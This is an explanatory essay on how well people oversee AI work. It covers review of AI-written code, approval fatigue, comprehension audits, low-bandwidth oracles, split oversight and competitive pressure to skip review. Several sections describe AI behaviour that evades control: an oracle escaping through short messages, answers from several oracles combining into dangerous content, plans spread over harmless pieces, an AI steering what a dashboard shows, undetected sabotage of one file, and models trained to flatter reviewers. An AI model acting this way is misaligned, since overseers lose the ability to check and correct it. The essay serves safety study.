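How closely people review code written with AI varies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from five coding agents were merged faster on average than those from human programmers, but four of the five agents received more comments than people did. More comments suggest more engagement, but they don't show that reviewers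 understood the code.

### The price of a reviewer's time

Loosmore's ratio of hours replaced to hours spent, which was at least 34 for Bun by Sumner's estimate, shows why a company might want less review. He calls it the agent's leverage, and divides the hours spent into planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result:

$$L_{\text{task}}=\frac{H_{\text{displaced}}}{t_{\text{planning}}+\sum_j t_{\text{interrupt}_j}+t_{\text{review}}}$$

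Suppose an agent does 40 hours' worth of work after half an hour of planning, six interruptions of five minutes each and an hour of review. Its leverage is 40 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 20. If nobody reviews the result, the leverage doubles to 40, but the formula doesn't account for the errors a review would have caught.

Better displays could also speed up review. If a good dashboard conveys "orders of magnitude" more bits per second than prose, as Loosmore claims, it would help most with review, where most of the information goes from the agent to the person. If a dashboard made review a hundred times faster, the leverage in the example would rise to 39.6, close to what it would be with no review.

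He offers no measurements for this claim and concedes that the capacity of human visual processing is poorly understood. A dashboard usually saves time by leaving things out. A green light next to "all tests passed" carries 1 bit, however many tests there were, and the reviewer has to trust whoever chose the tests. An AI that designs the dashboard gains influence by selecting what people see.

Loosmore suggests testing his framework by comparing a faster way of instructing an agent with a denser display of its results. If he is right, faster instructions should mainly shorten planning, and denser displays should mainly shorten review. In the long run, he expects review time to approach zero as automatic checks and other agents take over the work.

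### Approval without understanding

People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop examining them closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue and describe several habits that make it worse. For example, experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Reviewers also lose practice as machines take over more of the work, so they may be least prepared to step in when it matters most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not.

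One response is to ration attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which security teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day. One person handling them all in an eight-hour shift would have about six seconds for each. The teams said 83 percent were false alarms, and this teaches people to ignore alerts.

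Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that would estimate how busy the operator is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. When the operator had time, the system would show them an AI's full reasoning about an alert. When they were busy, it would show only the riskiest step or handle the alert itself. Nobody has tested whether such data predict how well people review. Conklin and colleagues recognise that handling more alerts automatically could train operators to approve the rest without thinking, so their design would require regular human checks and a record of everything the system handled.

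Another approach is to decide which claims need checking before the next step. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use "verification debt" to mean the checking left undone when people build on AI output. The length of the text doesn't determine how much checking it needs. A brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly assess a long summary of familiar material. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend "decision gates", at which researchers must either check the claims that the next stage depends on or have an accountable person explicitly accept the risk.

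Mathematics is the best case for such gates. If a computer can verify every step of a 300-page proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the theorem's formal statement, which might fit on one page. She still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means, as Celik and Al-Hashimi stress. But the computer checks the other pages completely, so her approval is worth much more than if she had skimmed them. Few tasks have a specification that is both short and complete. The instruction "Merge the duplicate patient records" is short, but it doesn't specify how to handle two patients who share a name and a birthday.

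Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and propose testing the reviewers. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain the work, as in the oral defence of a thesis, without help from an AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but would not have to explain things about neural networks that nobody in the field understands. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they had fixed the problem, and after repeated failures the unit could lose its permission to release anything.

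Sampling makes such audits practical. If the people responsible don't understand one contribution in five, 20 random audits have only about a 1 percent chance of missing the problem. But if a single flaw is hidden in one of 1,000 contributions, the same 20 audits have only a 2 percent chance of even selecting that contribution. The proposal is therefore better suited to detecting a general decline in understanding than to catching an AI that has sabotaged one file.

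### What a model can learn from approvals

Developers also use people's judgements to train models, so a reviewer's limits can affect later output. Suppose a person wants one of 1,024 equally likely things, and her feedback carries 4 bits about which one. In Cao's model, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − (4 + 1)/10, so the system chooses wrongly at least half the time. A million examples of what other people wanted in other situations wouldn't lower this minimum, because they don't reveal which of the 1,024 things this person wants now. Asking her more questions would help by providing more bits, but it would take more of her time.

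Cao adds that once a model has learned everything useful the feedback can convey, further training tends to fit the feedback's quirks. If reviewers like to be agreed with, for instance, the model learns to agree. Training on hasty approvals could therefore produce output that reviewers approve more often but that is no better in other ways. The result is theoretical, and Cao does not measure any real reviewer's capacity.

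### Answers from a fixed list

Reviewers have to deal with whatever the AI writes, while a narrow channel limits what it can write. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, for example, can only choose from a list of safe answers. The length of the list sets a limit that doesn't depend on human throughput or attention time, so it holds even if a machine carries out the answer instantly and nobody reads it.

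Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape human control, and that at least one possible message would get it released. The list of allowed messages must leave out every such message. If people can't check every entry, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. That length is hard to estimate and may be small, since 97 bits are enough to name a person, a day and a place.

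Suppose the list contains 500 companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The oracle earns a reward of 1 if its choice comes first and 0 if it comes last, with the other places in between. The reward has to depend on that answer alone, because an oracle that optimized for future rewards might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message.

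The same problem arises with several oracles. If people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but together they could produce any of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has vetted. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

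A short list doesn't guarantee honest answers either. If the oracle names a company and investors rush to buy its shares, the prediction may come true only because the oracle made it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about oracles in general. To avoid this problem, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

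They also describe an oracle that can give long answers. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating them. The protection comes from the oracle's incentives, not from a limit on information. But this works only for questions that a machine can later score, and the oracle predicts what would have happened if nobody had seen the answer. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies almost perfectly when its forecasts stayed hidden. When investors and customers could see the forecasts, their reactions kept the forecasts inaccurate.

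The fixed list makes the oracle much less useful. A medical oracle could not suggest a treatment that wasn't on the list, and it could not explain its choice. The answer "Treatment 3" leaves little room for manipulation, but the patient has no argument to check, so she has to rely on the oracle's track record. Establishing a track record is sometimes expensive. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that an oracle could choose which research project to fund, and that people could judge the choice by funding a second project at random for comparison.

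### Overseers who see only small messages

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has explored a way to protect the people who supervise an AI from what they read. William Saunders describes it in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, but warns that he may have misunderstood Christiano. In the general method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team. The new assistant is faster, so a team built around it can tackle harder questions, and the process repeats.

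In the "low-bandwidth" version, each overseer sees only a small piece of the task at a time. A long text might contain an argument that deceives the overseer, or something so unusual that they respond badly. A very short message has much less room for either. If every message contained at most 20 bits, developers could in principle test the overseer's response to all of the about a million possible messages. With 1,000-bit messages, they could test only a negligible fraction.

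The drawback is that nobody sees the whole task. Christiano acknowledges that overseers would do some tasks less well, such as translating a sentence they can see only in fragments. If a 1,000-word contract were split into 20 pieces of 50 words, overseers might have to compare 190 pairs of pieces to find two clauses that contradict each other, and 1,140 triples to find a problem that involves three clauses. A good way of splitting the work would avoid most of these comparisons, but someone would have to find it first.

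The way a question is split must also keep people in control. Saunders points out that a natural-seeming split of "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" would produce an action chosen to suit an approximate model of the user's values, which could be wrong. Short messages also don't rule out a harmful plan spread over thousands of harmless-looking pieces, much as two oracles that are each safe alone can be dangerous together.

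### Programs held to human speed

Zheng and Meister note that programs may play the video game StarCraft against people in tournaments only if organisers slow them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. This limit prevents a program from winning simply by giving more commands than a person could, much as a human go-between would prevent an AI from steering 200 drones at once.

A limit on speed doesn't limit skill, because a program can use the time between actions to choose the next one well. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league in 2019 while playing under a cap on how often it could act. Such a cap also limits only the number of actions, not the information each one carries. A click that picks out one of 1,000 places on a map can carry about 10 bits, so five such clicks a second could carry about 50.

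The organisers can enforce the cap because every program in the tournament has to obey it. A company that slows down its own agents can't be sure that its rivals will slow down theirs.

### Competition

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI that only informs or advises people would lose out to competing AI that acts on its own. An AI that can act without waiting for a person gets more done, which gives its owner an economic advantage. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

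Practices at software companies fit the first part of this argument. The company that He and colleagues studied met its target by letting a growing share of changes skip human review, even though nobody had asked for less review. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people handle only exceptions. Cherny placed Anthropic one step below that stage and moving towards it.

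The best reply is that speed is an advantage only where the human step causes most of the delay and mistakes cost less than waiting. A day of review adds almost nothing to a drug trial that lasts five years. Suppose a review costs £5 and prevents an error in one case out of 100. If an error costs £10,000, each review saves £100 on average, and a company that skips reviews will lose to one that keeps them. The company that skips them will win if an error costs only £100, because each review then saves £1 on average, less than the £5 it costs.

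This calculation leaves out harm to anyone other than the company. Liability for damage would add that harm to the company's costs, and a legal requirement would impose the same delay on every competitor, as the tournament rules do in StarCraft. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law already requires people who operate nuclear plants, manufacture medicines or certify accounts to prove their knowledge. However, such rules might not bind rivals in other countries. People might also sign without understanding what they are approving, as happened with the silent approvals at the software company.

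Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for work that consists of many quick decisions where each mistake does little harm, such as routine changes to software. Human approval is more likely to last where decisions are few and mistakes are serious. A doctor can read 20 prescriptions a day with care, but no engineer could have read the million lines of code that Bun gained in 11 days.
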